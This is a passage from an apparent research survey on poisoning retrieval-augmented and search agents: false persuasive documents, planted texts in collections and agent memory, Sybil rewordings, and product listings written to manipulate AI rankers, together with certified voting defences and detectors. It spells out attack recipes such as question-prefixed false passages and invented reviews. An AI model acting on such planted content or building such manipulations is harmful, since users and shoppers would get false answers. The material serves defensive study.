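Agents often stop searching once they have found a direct answer. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it. It found at least one true record in every run, but the share in which it found a complete chain fell from 45 to 16 percent. Salesforce also observed fewer searches and higher confidence. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5 searched about as much as before, with 6.6 tool calls instead of 6.5, but it did not search more when sources disagreed.

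*DRNOISE* divides the chance of a false answer into two parts:

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

- d is the chance that the agent gives the planted answer.
- r is the chance that it finds a refutation before it stops searching.
- δ₀ is the chance that it gives the planted answer without having found a refutation.
- δ₁ is the chance that it gives the planted answer despite having found one.

In a simple case, the agent always believes the false document until it finds a refutation and never afterwards, so δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = 0. Suppose the refutation takes m searches to assemble, and before each search the agent stops with probability s. It completes all m searches with probability (1 − s)ᵐ, which gives

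d = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If the agent needs four searches and has a one-in-five chance of stopping each time, it gives the false answer 59 percent of the time. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops long before it reaches the limit.

GPT-5.4 comes fairly close to this simple case. When the researchers put all the true records directly into its prompt, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it. This suggests that it can usually weigh the evidence correctly once it has everything, which agrees with Schlichtkrull's finding that models reject most false texts when a refutation is in the prompt. But in two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even though it had already received text refuting it.

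### What makes a false document persuasive

**Relevance.** Models favour a document that appears to answer the question directly. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes 2024 experiments by Wan and colleagues in which models given conflicting documents relied on relevance to the question, often more than on the signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references. In *DRNOISE*, adding a true report that answered the question as directly as the false one recovered much of the lost accuracy, which fits this finding.

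Zhu and colleagues varied several other features of their false documents one at a time. The figures are averages over the six combinations of framework and model:

| What they varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Authority of the institution: high / medium / low | 61.0% / 57.7% / 46.2% |
| Style: scientific paper / blog / news article / social post | 61.0% / 53.0% / 44.0% / 37.5% |
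| Number of false documents: one / three / five | 54.7% / 61.0% / 58.3% |
| Place in the search results: front / spread out / back | 66.2% / 65.5% / 64.5% |
| When the agent received it: at the start / during research / just before writing | 40.5% / 44.2% / 85.5% |

**Authority.** The style of a scientific paper had a larger effect than the standing of the institution behind it. Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to the institution, and its rate fell from 54 percent for a high-authority source to 8 percent for a low-authority one. An attacker can easily imitate both features by choosing the format and inventing an institute. In *DRNOISE*, presenting the false claim as an official audit report was no more effective than presenting it as a trade review. In both cases, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in about 83 percent of the tasks it had previously solved.

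When the false claim appeared instead in an anonymous forum post with hedged wording, the share of answers that changed fell to 54.3 percent. The post was both less authoritative and less certain, so the test can't separate the two effects.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, each with a named source. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference. The researchers reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent with additional training, while preserving at least 72.5 percent of the models' original preferences between sources.

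Repetition made much less difference in Zhu and colleagues' open-source agents, where five documents worked little better than one. This is probably because the tests differed. Schuster and colleagues made two claims compete directly, so repeating one could decide which prevailed, whereas a single false document persuaded Zhu's agents in more than half of the cases. Rewording the copies may make them more effective. According to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), an earlier experiment found that several paraphrases of one argument can change a model's belief more readily than the same number of different documents. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping related records before the model reads them so that copies do not gain extra weight, but it is difficult to recognise which documents are copies.

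**Position and timing.** Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust whatever appears at the top of the search results, but they tested only the top position. Zhu and colleagues' results count against this explanation, at least for agents that read all ten results. Timing mattered far more than position. A document that arrived just before the agent wrote its report was about twice as effective as one that arrived at the start, presumably because no later research could displace it. *FORGE* (2026) describes a different harm from early documents, which shape a research agent's plan, so that one false document can lead the agent to search for more material of the same kind.

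Accurate documents can also mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tests search agents with factual pages that closely resemble the answer to a question but fail one of the question's conditions. For example, a laptop seller could publish an accurate page for a model that meets all of a buyer's requirements except the weight limit. Fact-checking each sentence on the page would not catch the mistake, which is to treat the page as an answer.

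### More searching and longer reasoning

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on shopping questions. The researchers invented brands and added pages recommending them to a collection of 72,039 real web pages. The false pages came in three versions: a bare claim, the same claim inside a natural-looking guide or review, and the claim with apparent support, such as ratings, certificates and user feedback, all from the same attacker. When Claude Opus 4.8 came across an invented brand, it recommended the brand 29.7 percent of the time with the bare claim and 51.6 percent with the apparent support. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 33.3 and 46.8 percent.

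Bi and colleagues tested repeated searching with two of the models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Both recommended invented brands less often when they could search and open pages over several rounds than when they received the top pages from one search. But they did not become reliably better at identifying the evidence as untrustworthy, so a user reading their answers would not necessarily learn that someone had planted the pages.

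Longer reasoning helped the same two models. The table shows how often they recommended an invented brand they had come across:

| Model and prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, ordinary prompt | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Kimi K3, cautious prompt | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary prompt | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, cautious prompt | 43.3% | 23.5% |

By contrast, in an earlier benchmark, *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), reasoning models handled unreliable information worse than other models in most scenarios, and they sometimes invented explanations that made the bad information seem sensible. Bi and colleagues provide better evidence about reasoning itself because they switched it on and off within the same model, but they did so for only two models and one kind of task.

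Telling agents to be careful gave uneven results. Bi and colleagues' cautious prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.8's rate to between 17.2 and 33.3 percent, depending on the version of the false page, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the ten models, it raised the share of runs in which the agent obtained independent evidence about the brand from about 2 percent to about 17 percent, and increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter. In 23 runs with the cautious prompt, the agent accepted the brand before obtaining independent evidence, and in 17 of those it then dropped the brand. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents seldom check and that checking usually works when they do.

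*DRNOISE* reports that a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy under attack from 12 to 28 percent. More specific instructions, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to between 64 and 67 percent. However, the people who wrote the specific instructions knew what form the false document would take, and a developer defending a real agent would not.

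Zhu and colleagues tested defences closer to Schlichtkrull's full procedure. They instructed one of the two frameworks to treat information as unverified until it was corroborated, and they added a second agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report. Without a defence, between 60 and 76 percent of the reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The instruction alone reduced this to between 37 and 57 percent, and the second agent alone to between 20 and 58 percent. With both defences, the lowest rate was 15 percent, but the rate for Intern-S1-Pro was 62 percent, higher than with either defence alone.

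A likely reason is that the second agent searched the same material as the first, including the false documents, so it could find the same falsehood and take it as confirmation. As with the forged invoice, a useful check needs a source that the attacker cannot edit. To check the flood charity, an agent would need a source like the official register of charities rather than a page of testimonials.

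## Poisoned document collections

Many retrieval-augmented systems search a fixed collection, such as a company's files or a copy of Wikipedia, instead of the open web. An attacker who can add a few texts to the collection can write them to make the system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind. Other researchers have since built defences that take a vote among the retrieved documents. For some questions, the researchers can prove that a few planted documents will not change the answer.

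### What a planted text must do

A retriever converts the question and every text in the collection into lists of numbers called embeddings, then returns the texts whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the planted text is among the few texts the retriever returns. The generation condition is that a model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the planted text alone.

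The two can conflict. A text that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer, while a persuasive false passage may rank too low for the model ever to see it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, a short false passage written by a language model and, in front of it, the target question itself. They also tested each part alone on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions:

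| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

PoisonedRAG's best-known result is its 97 percent success rate. The attacker planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts, without seeing the collection or the retriever. On two other question sets, the attack succeeded 99 and 91 percent of the time. These figures are dated, since the main model was Google's PaLM 2. The system also retrieved only five texts per question, so the planted ones made up nearly everything the model read. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the results.

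### Attacks with a single document

CorruptRAG, an attack introduced in the same 2025 paper, plants text that describes the correct answer as outdated and supplies an invented newer one. This gives the model a reason to discount documents that contain the correct answer.

Adding more correct documents gives only limited protection against a planted one. *MIRAGE* (2025) tested one planted document against one to five correct ones on biomedical questions. When the attack targeted a particular fact, its success rate fell from 78.3 percent with one correct document to 63.0 percent with five. A simple majority vote among the documents would have rejected the planted one in nearly all these cases, but a model that reads them all together does not decide by majority.

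The method in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) produces fluent planted texts, but it assumes the attacker knows the retriever's internal workings. The same paper cites a comparison of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which larger collections made attacks less effective.

### Memory that the agent writes itself

An agent's memory is also a document collection, except that the agent adds to it as it works. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the cycle with two equations:

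M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

- M_t is the content of the memory after session t.
- τ_t is the record of that session, including every tool result.
- U is whatever the memory system does to store new material.
- x_t is the user's request, and c_t is what the system retrieves for it.
- ρ is the retrieval method.

A false tool result in session 3 becomes part of τ₃ and can enter M₃. From there it can reach session 4 or session 40, even though the attacker changed only that one tool result. The Acme account number was carried between sessions this way.

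Current models readily store such material. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to try to make assistants save invented facts about their users. This worked up to 99.8 percent of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95 percent with Kimi-K2.6. These figures measure only how often the facts were saved. A stored falsehood does no harm until the system retrieves it and the model relies on it.

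Earlier attacks on memory were less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would prevent it.

An agent's memory is hard to protect without making it less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving material freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. Checking material before the agent stores it stops some attacks, but *MemPoison* (2026) reports that these checks are much weaker against attacks that go beyond directly corrupting an entry. Such attacks include falsehoods made up of several parts and entries that have no effect until a certain context arises.

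If a collection holds ten documents on the same point, the accurate ones can outweigh a false one, but an agent's memory often holds only one entry for a delivery address or preferred supplier, so no other entry contradicts it if it is false.

### A vote among isolated answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a defence called RobustRAG. If the system retrieves ten documents, it asks the model the same question ten times, showing it one document each time. The model may answer that it does not know. Ordinary code then combines the answers. A planted document can corrupt the answer based on it, but it cannot affect how the model reads the other nine.

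For a multiple-choice question, the code simply counts votes. Suppose the leading answer has a votes, the runner-up has b, and an attacker can replace any m of the documents. The attacker does the most damage by replacing documents that support the leader with documents that support the runner-up. Each replacement takes one vote from the leader and gives one to its rival, leaving a − m votes against b + m. The answer is safe when

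a − m > b + m

or, rearranged, when a − b > 2m. Every other answer started with at most b votes, so none of them can overtake the leader either.

Suppose ten documents mention a museum, and a user asks which day it closes. Eight documents say Monday, one says Tuesday and one gives no day. If the attacker replaces three of the Monday documents with ones that say Tuesday, Monday still wins by 5 votes to 4. If the attacker replaces four, Tuesday wins by 5 to 4. If all ten documents had said Monday, Monday would still win after four replacements but would tie after five.

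This argument holds for any wording of the planted documents, because each document can cast at most one vote. The result is a robustness certificate, a proof that an answer cannot change if an attacker corrupts no more than a stated number of documents. Unlike a test, which covers only the attacks someone tried, the certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Xiang and colleagues focus on a weaker attacker who can add documents but not alter existing ones. Since the system still reads only ten documents, m new ones replace the m lowest-ranked. The answer is safe if it leads by more than m votes among the remaining documents. In the museum example, suppose the four lowest-ranked documents are the one for Tuesday, the one without a day and two for Monday. If the attacker adds four false documents for Tuesday, Monday still wins by six votes to four, because the attacker cannot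 choose which documents to replace.

A certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. If the museum had changed its closing day and eight documents still listed the old one, the vote would protect that wrong answer equally well.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Votes are harder to count when answers are free text rather than multiple choice, because "Monday" and "it closes on Mondays" give the same answer as different strings. For short answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each isolated answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It discards rare keywords and asks the model to answer again from only the remaining ones, without any documents. For longer texts, another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word across the isolated readings, so a planted document can add at most 1 to any word's total.

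Certifying the keyword version takes more work. Some keywords have too many votes for the attacker to remove them, and others have too few for the attacker to keep them in. The certification program tries every combination of the keywords in between and records the worst resulting answer. If there are too many combinations to try, it gives no certificate.

Xiang and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of questions for which the answer is correct and provably stays correct. With GPT-3.5, ten documents and one planted document, they obtained these results:

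| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

The middle column shows how much the defence lowers performance when nobody attacks, between 4 and 17 points here. With the small model Mistral-7B, however, the keyword version answered 71 percent of the short RealtimeQA questions, slightly more than the 69 percent without a defence. The certified figures fall steeply as answers get longer, because free text gives the attacker more ways to change the outcome.

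The certificates also weaken against an attacker who can alter existing documents. With Mistral-7B, certified accuracy fell from 71 to 59 percent on multiple choice and from 38 to 28 percent on short RealtimeQA answers.

RobustRAG's accuracy under an actual attack was well above the certified minimum. When Xiang and colleagues planted one false document in the style of PoisonedRAG, Mistral-7B without a defence answered 16 percent of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 80 percent. With RobustRAG, it answered 72 percent correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15 percent. For GPT-3.5, RobustRAG cut the share of attacker's answers from 31.6 to 4.6 percent, but accuracy stayed at 51.6 percent because other wrong answers or refusals replaced the attacker's answers.

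Newer attacks do better against this kind of defence. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a single planted document against a system modelled on RobustRAG, using 100 questions from each of three sets. The attack succeeded on 43, 39 and 20 percent of the questions in the three sets. This is consistent with the certificates, which cover only questions where the correct answer has a large enough lead. RobustRAG's threshold for short answers may explain how one document can succeed. A keyword survives if it appears in at least three of the answers given, or in at least a fifth of them if that is fewer. When only five documents produce an answer, a keyword from just one of them survives.

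### Later certified defences

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that RobustRAG loses accuracy because it reduces documents to keywords or word probabilities. Their system also gets a separate answer from each document, but it uses these answers only to select documents. A small model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest group of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads the selected documents together.

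With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, this recovered nearly all the lost accuracy:

| Test | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no attack | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| Natural Questions, no attack | 66.6% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Biographies, no attack (out of 100) | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| RealtimeQA, top document corrupted | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Natural Questions, top document corrupted | 31.2% | 57.6% | 59.6% |

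The corrupted documents in this table contained injected commands. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

Their guarantee differs from that of a vote count. If the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker seldom errs, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The theorem applies only when that number is large enough, so only experiments support using the method with ten documents. The method also catches a planted document only if it contradicts the honest ones. Shen and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption when the attacker wants a specific false answer, but a document that only leaves out a product's faults may not contradict any others.

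*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works with embeddings instead of answers. It forms every combination of, say, three of the eight retrieved documents and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. It then passes on a weighted average from the combination at the cluster's centre. The proof requires more than half of the combinations to be free of planted documents. Eight documents give 56 combinations of three. With one planted document, 35 of these are clean, but with two only 20 are, so in this setting the proof holds for at most one planted document among the eight.

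The certificate limits how far planted documents can shift the average embedding. It says nothing directly about whether the model's answer is correct. Tan and colleagues also ran RobustRAG in their own tests, using PoisonedRAG as the attack:

| Model and questions | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | None | 61% | 26% | 46% |
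| | RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| | PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | None | 67% | 31% | 45% |
| | RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| | PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | None | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| | RobustRAG | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| | PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate throughout, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack with Mistral-7B. With Vicuna-7B, when nothing was poisoned, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 19 points and PRA-RAG by 14. On the newer GPT-5-mini, PRA-RAG kept the attack success rate between 0 and 9 percent across three question sets, with accuracy under attack between 43 and 59 percent.

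*RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents whose representations inside a second model lie far from the rest. Its certificate depends on an honest majority, and it assumes that the attacker has no access to the second model.

### One author behind many pages

All these proofs assume a limit on the number of bad documents. Xiang and colleagues justify the limit by pointing to web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. Shen and colleagues add that search engines have fought manipulated rankings for more than two decades. The argument is weaker for a shared company folder, where nobody ranks the documents by reputation. PoisonedRAG exceeded the limit, since its five texts filled nearly all five places in the retrieved results. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG by planting a single passage that repeated the false content.

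The m in the voting condition counts documents, but one attacker can write several. Four false documents about the museum could come from four dishonest people or from one person in an afternoon. Some real campaigns on the open web also spread a claim over many pages. ReliabilityRAG has the same weakness. If one author supplies six of ten documents and those six agree with one another, they form the largest consistent group, and the software discards the four honest documents.

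Removing duplicates seems an obvious remedy. Lee and Kim (2026) tested how well it works in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. (In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many.) For each of 500 questions, they gave the model Qwen2.5-72B ten passages, of which six were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were neutral. The planted passages were either near-identical copies or rewordings of the same claim.

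| Planted passages | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | No answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Six different wordings | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Passages with different wordings produced the attacker's answer almost six times as often as identical copies did. The copies still did harm, because the model mostly declined to answer or gave an unrelated wrong answer. Without planted passages, the same model answered 43 to 47 percent of questions correctly on the full benchmark. An attack success rate would have missed nearly all of the harm from the copies because it counts only the attacker's answers.

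A filter based on shared words caught every group of copies but none of the reworded groups. At one setting, filters that compare embeddings caught 98.6 percent of the reworded groups but also flagged 12.1 percent of legitimate pairs of passages on the same topic. A stricter setting flagged only 0.2 percent of legitimate pairs but caught only 2.0 percent of the attacks. *GuardRAG* (2026), which looks for suspicious clusters of documents, has the same difficulty, because honest documents that agree closely can resemble a coordinated attack.

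When the planted passages had to compete for places in the results, the attack was weaker, and five models gave the attacker's answer to between 14.6 and 21.7 percent of questions.

The similarity of reports is a poor guide to how much independent evidence they provide, because that depends on where the evidence came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. One has studied its audited accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Their reports provide three pieces of evidence even if they are almost identical. If all three had instead read the same newspaper article, their reports would provide only one, however differently they were worded.

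Honest copying therefore also makes a vote less reliable. If all eight documents that give the day as Monday copied it from one press release, the count of eight overstates the evidence. An attacker who altered the press release before the others copied it would gain eight votes with one change. The certificate would not account for this, because it treats the eight as separate documents. Schlichtkrull makes a related objection to RobustRAG, that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together.

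*Socrates-RAG* (2026) observes that searching again can return more copies of the attacker's claim. When *ShieldRAG* (2026) looks for new evidence on an answer, it excludes the documents that suggested that answer, but it cannot guarantee that the new evidence is independent or truthful. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) notes that extra agents may even amplify the error if they share the same corrupted material.

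### Questions that need several documents

Isolation also works only if a single document can answer the question. Suppose a user asks which day the museum that owns a certain painting is closed. One page says that the painting hangs in the Harbour Museum, and another says that the Harbour Museum closes on Mondays. A model that reads either page alone has to answer that it does not know, and the other eight pages don't help. No answer has any votes, so a single planted page that names a day wins with one vote. A model without the defence would at least have read both true pages together.

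ReliabilityRAG reads its selected documents together at the end, but this would not help in the example because both true pages would already have been removed. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, the software removed every document that led to "I don't know" before it checked for contradictions.

Reading documents in small groups helps only if the right two pages are in the same group. It also reduces the number of votes. Ten documents in groups of three make four groups, so one planted document can corrupt a quarter of the votes.

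Test results on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require two documents, are better than this example suggests. In Tan and colleagues' tests without an attack, RobustRAG with Mistral-7B answered 57 percent of these questions, about as many as the undefended system. Presumably one document, or the model's own knowledge, is often enough. But under attack, RobustRAG gave the planted answer 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent on Natural Questions.

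Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. For questions that need several passages, they suggest splitting the question into parts and holding a vote on each. For the painting, the system would first look up which museum owns it and then when that museum closes. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) finds that filters which judge one passage at a time fail on such questions, and that splitting the question fixes this.

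The combined answer is only as safe as its weaker part. If the museum's name wins by 8 votes to 1, it still wins after an attacker replaces three supporting documents. If the closing day wins by 4 to 1, it withstands only one replacement. An attacker who knows this will replace two pages about opening hours rather than any about the painting.

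## Product listings written to win AI rankings

A vote among documents works best when most of their authors have no stake in the answer, but almost every product listing comes from a seller who wants the top place. A language model that recommends products has to read those listings, so some sellers now write them to influence its recommendations. This is a form of generative engine optimization, which means writing or changing content so that AI systems cite it, rank it higher or recommend it.

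### How a shopping assistant ranks products

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopper who asks an assistant for a good camera. The assistant turns the request into queries for a search engine such as Google or Amazon, which returns a list of candidates. A language model, the ranker, then reads each candidate's text, such as its name, description and reviews, and writes a ranked list of recommendations.

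Sellers write the descriptions that the AI ranker reads, and they profit when it ranks their products higher. A seller can't edit a rival's listing or the shopper's request, but writing a more persuasive listing of their own may be enough to raise its rank. Reading each text in isolation, as the product recommender described earlier does, would not remove this influence.

The order of the search results matters too. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) moved randomly chosen retail products to the top of the list that GPT-4o-mini read, and the products rose by an average of 2.77 places in its recommendations. With the best method of rewriting descriptions, products rose by 0.36 places. The favored position can also change, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the model's preference from the bottom row of products to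 the top row.

### The origin of the "40 percent" claim

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization in a paper first published in November 2023. Marketers often repeat the paper's claim that rewriting a page can raise its visibility by up to 40 percent. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* traces this figure to an experiment in which GPT-3.5 used the top five Google results to answer questions, after the researchers had rewritten one of the results. They measured each source's share of the answer, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations raised the rewritten source's share from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of about 41 percent.

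The rewritten page was always among the five sources, so the figure doesn't show whether a search engine would have found it. In SAGEO Arena, a later benchmark that included the search stage, rewriting only the body of pages reduced their final citations by about 6 percent, because the rewritten pages did worse in the search.

### Fifteen methods on the same products

Researchers have since published many ways to raise a product's rank, each with its own test. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 of them on the same 729 items, mostly products, with four language models as rankers. For each item, they changed only its own description and had the ranker sort the list in ten random orders. They took the item's median rank before the change (r_b) and after it (r_a), and calculated

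gain = (r_b − r_a) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of items in the list. Moving from last place to first gives a gain of 1. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is slightly less than one place.

Three of the methods need a copy of the ranker's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They use the weights to calculate which added text would raise the product's ranking most, and this text is often garbled. Ten methods have a language model rewrite the description in a set style, for instance with more statistics or a more confident tone, without querying the ranker. In the remaining two, a language model writes a persuasive passage to add to the description. One makes a single attempt. The other, TAP, tests its attempts on the live ranker and refines the most successful ones, for up to five rounds.

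The table gives results for the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns concern filters.

| Method | Gain | Items moved to first place | Edits flagged by an AI judge | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after judge and keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: StealthRank | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Weights: RAF | 0.026 | 6% | 55% | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Rewrite: all styles combined | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
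| Rewrite: quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite: confident tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Added passage, one attempt | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| TAP, 8-billion-parameter writer | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| TAP, 14-billion-parameter writer | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |

Repeatedly querying the live ranker worked best, rewriting without queries came second, and optimizing on the ranker's own weights worked worst. TAP needed an average of 74 ranker outputs per item and used about 300 GPU hours, compared with 430 for StealthRank and 400 for RAF.

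Access to the weights helped so little partly because the three methods that use them optimized their text for one ranking prompt, and the benchmark then used another. Nimase and colleagues chose this set-up because an attacker with the weights would still not know a shop's private prompt, but they acknowledge that an attacker who did know it could be stronger. TAP had an advantage because it used the live ranker's answers, which reflected the real prompt. TAP's lead over the best rewriting style was too small to rule out chance, and on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest ranker to influence, the two performed about equally well.

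Published gains are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how researchers measure them. When Nimase and colleagues scored one set of StealthRank texts, the average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's original evaluation program and 0.05 under their shared rules. The combined rewriting style gained the equivalent of about 0.7 places in a list of ten on GPT-4o-mini, but Puerto and colleagues measured a gain of at most 0.18 places for the same style and model.

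### What filters catch at a tolerable error rate

Nimase and colleagues also asked another language model to judge whether each description contained text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6 percent of the original descriptions. At that setting, it flagged every StealthRank text but only 10 percent of the confident rewrites and 31 percent of the combined ones. Most of the rewrites it flagged in those two styles had not helped the product. It failed to flag more than 90 percent of those that moved a product to first place.

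A simple list of promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", caught different edits than the other filter did. It flagged 74 percent of the combined rewrites but only 19 percent of those that added statistics. Using both filters removed most of the gains but also flagged 10 percent of the original descriptions. Filters that look for unnatural wording caught only the garbled strings, because the rewrites read more smoothly than the originals.

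A threshold that works in one shop may flag too many original listings in another. Nimase and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5 percent of the original listings in four of their collections, but it flagged 43 percent in the fifth. They didn't test a seller who also optimizes against the judge, so a determined seller might do better than these figures suggest.

### Arguments and reviews added to a listing

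Jin and colleagues developed a stronger method called CORE, which also learns from the ranker's answers. In its main form it works as follows:

1. A language model receives the search results and the desired ranking, and drafts a justification for that ranking.
2. The software adds the draft to the target product's listing and asks the ranker to sort the products.
3. A second model compares the result with the desired ranking and revises the draft.
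4. The process repeats until the two rankings are similar enough or the attempts run out.

The added text takes one of two forms. The argument-style version is a step-by-step argument that leads from a shopper's needs to the target product. The review-style version presents the same reasoning in the past tense, as the account of an invented customer who bought the product and compared it with others.

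Jin and colleagues tested CORE on Amazon products in 15 categories, always promoting the last of ten search results. With the better version of the added text for each case, the product reached the top five in 91.4 percent of trials, the top three in 86.6 percent and first place in 80.3 percent. Without the added text, it never reached the top five. Arguments worked better on GPT-4o and Claude 4, while reviews worked better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3. The reviews were almost as fluent as ordinary listings, so a filter for unnatural text would have little to detect.

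*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* points out that CORE measures changes within a fixed list of ten products, so a seller whose product never appears in the search results gains nothing from it. Another team ran CORE's published program with GPT-4o-mini as the ranker and at most five attempts per product. The effects were smaller but still large, with arguments bringing the product to first place in 32.8 percent of cases and reviews in 55.6 percent.

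### A single mention in an ordinary article

A company can also promote a brand outside its own listings. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani (2026) had a language model rewrite one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles, on topics such as travel, health and finance, to mention an invented brand. The sentence was not allowed to recommend or praise the brand, link to it, or give the AI system instructions. A second model checked each rewritten sentence and sent back any that sounded like advertising.

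The altered articles then went into a retrieval-augmented system, which answered questions that never named the brand. When a question closely matched an article and the brand fit the article's subject, the passage with the brand was among the ten retrieved 82.2 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini then mentioned the brand in 62.7 percent of its answers and recommended it in 45.3 percent, although the article did not recommend it. For broader questions about the subject, it mentioned the brand in 35.3 percent of answers and recommended it in 24.6 percent.

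Eight people also rated 25 of these paragraphs and 25 from a simpler prompt. They judged the first set promotional 31 percent of the time and the second 57 percent of the time.

On the open web, an unknown brand would compete with familiar ones and with far more than 1,000 articles, so the real rates would probably be lower. But the experiment shows that a model can turn a neutral mention into a recommendation. Kriplani suggests systems require several independent sources before they name an unfamiliar business and link each brand to the passage it came from, but neither idea has test results yet.

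### SCI-Defense, a detector for persuasion

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, start from the observation that a listing usually has to give the ranker a reason to prefer it. Their detector has a language model score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads towards a purchase. The overall score is

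S = max(w₁s₁ + … + w₅s₅, b)

- s₁ to s₅ are the five scores.
- w₁ to w₅ are fixed weights that add up to 1.
- b depends on the highest of the five scores, m. It equals 0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise.

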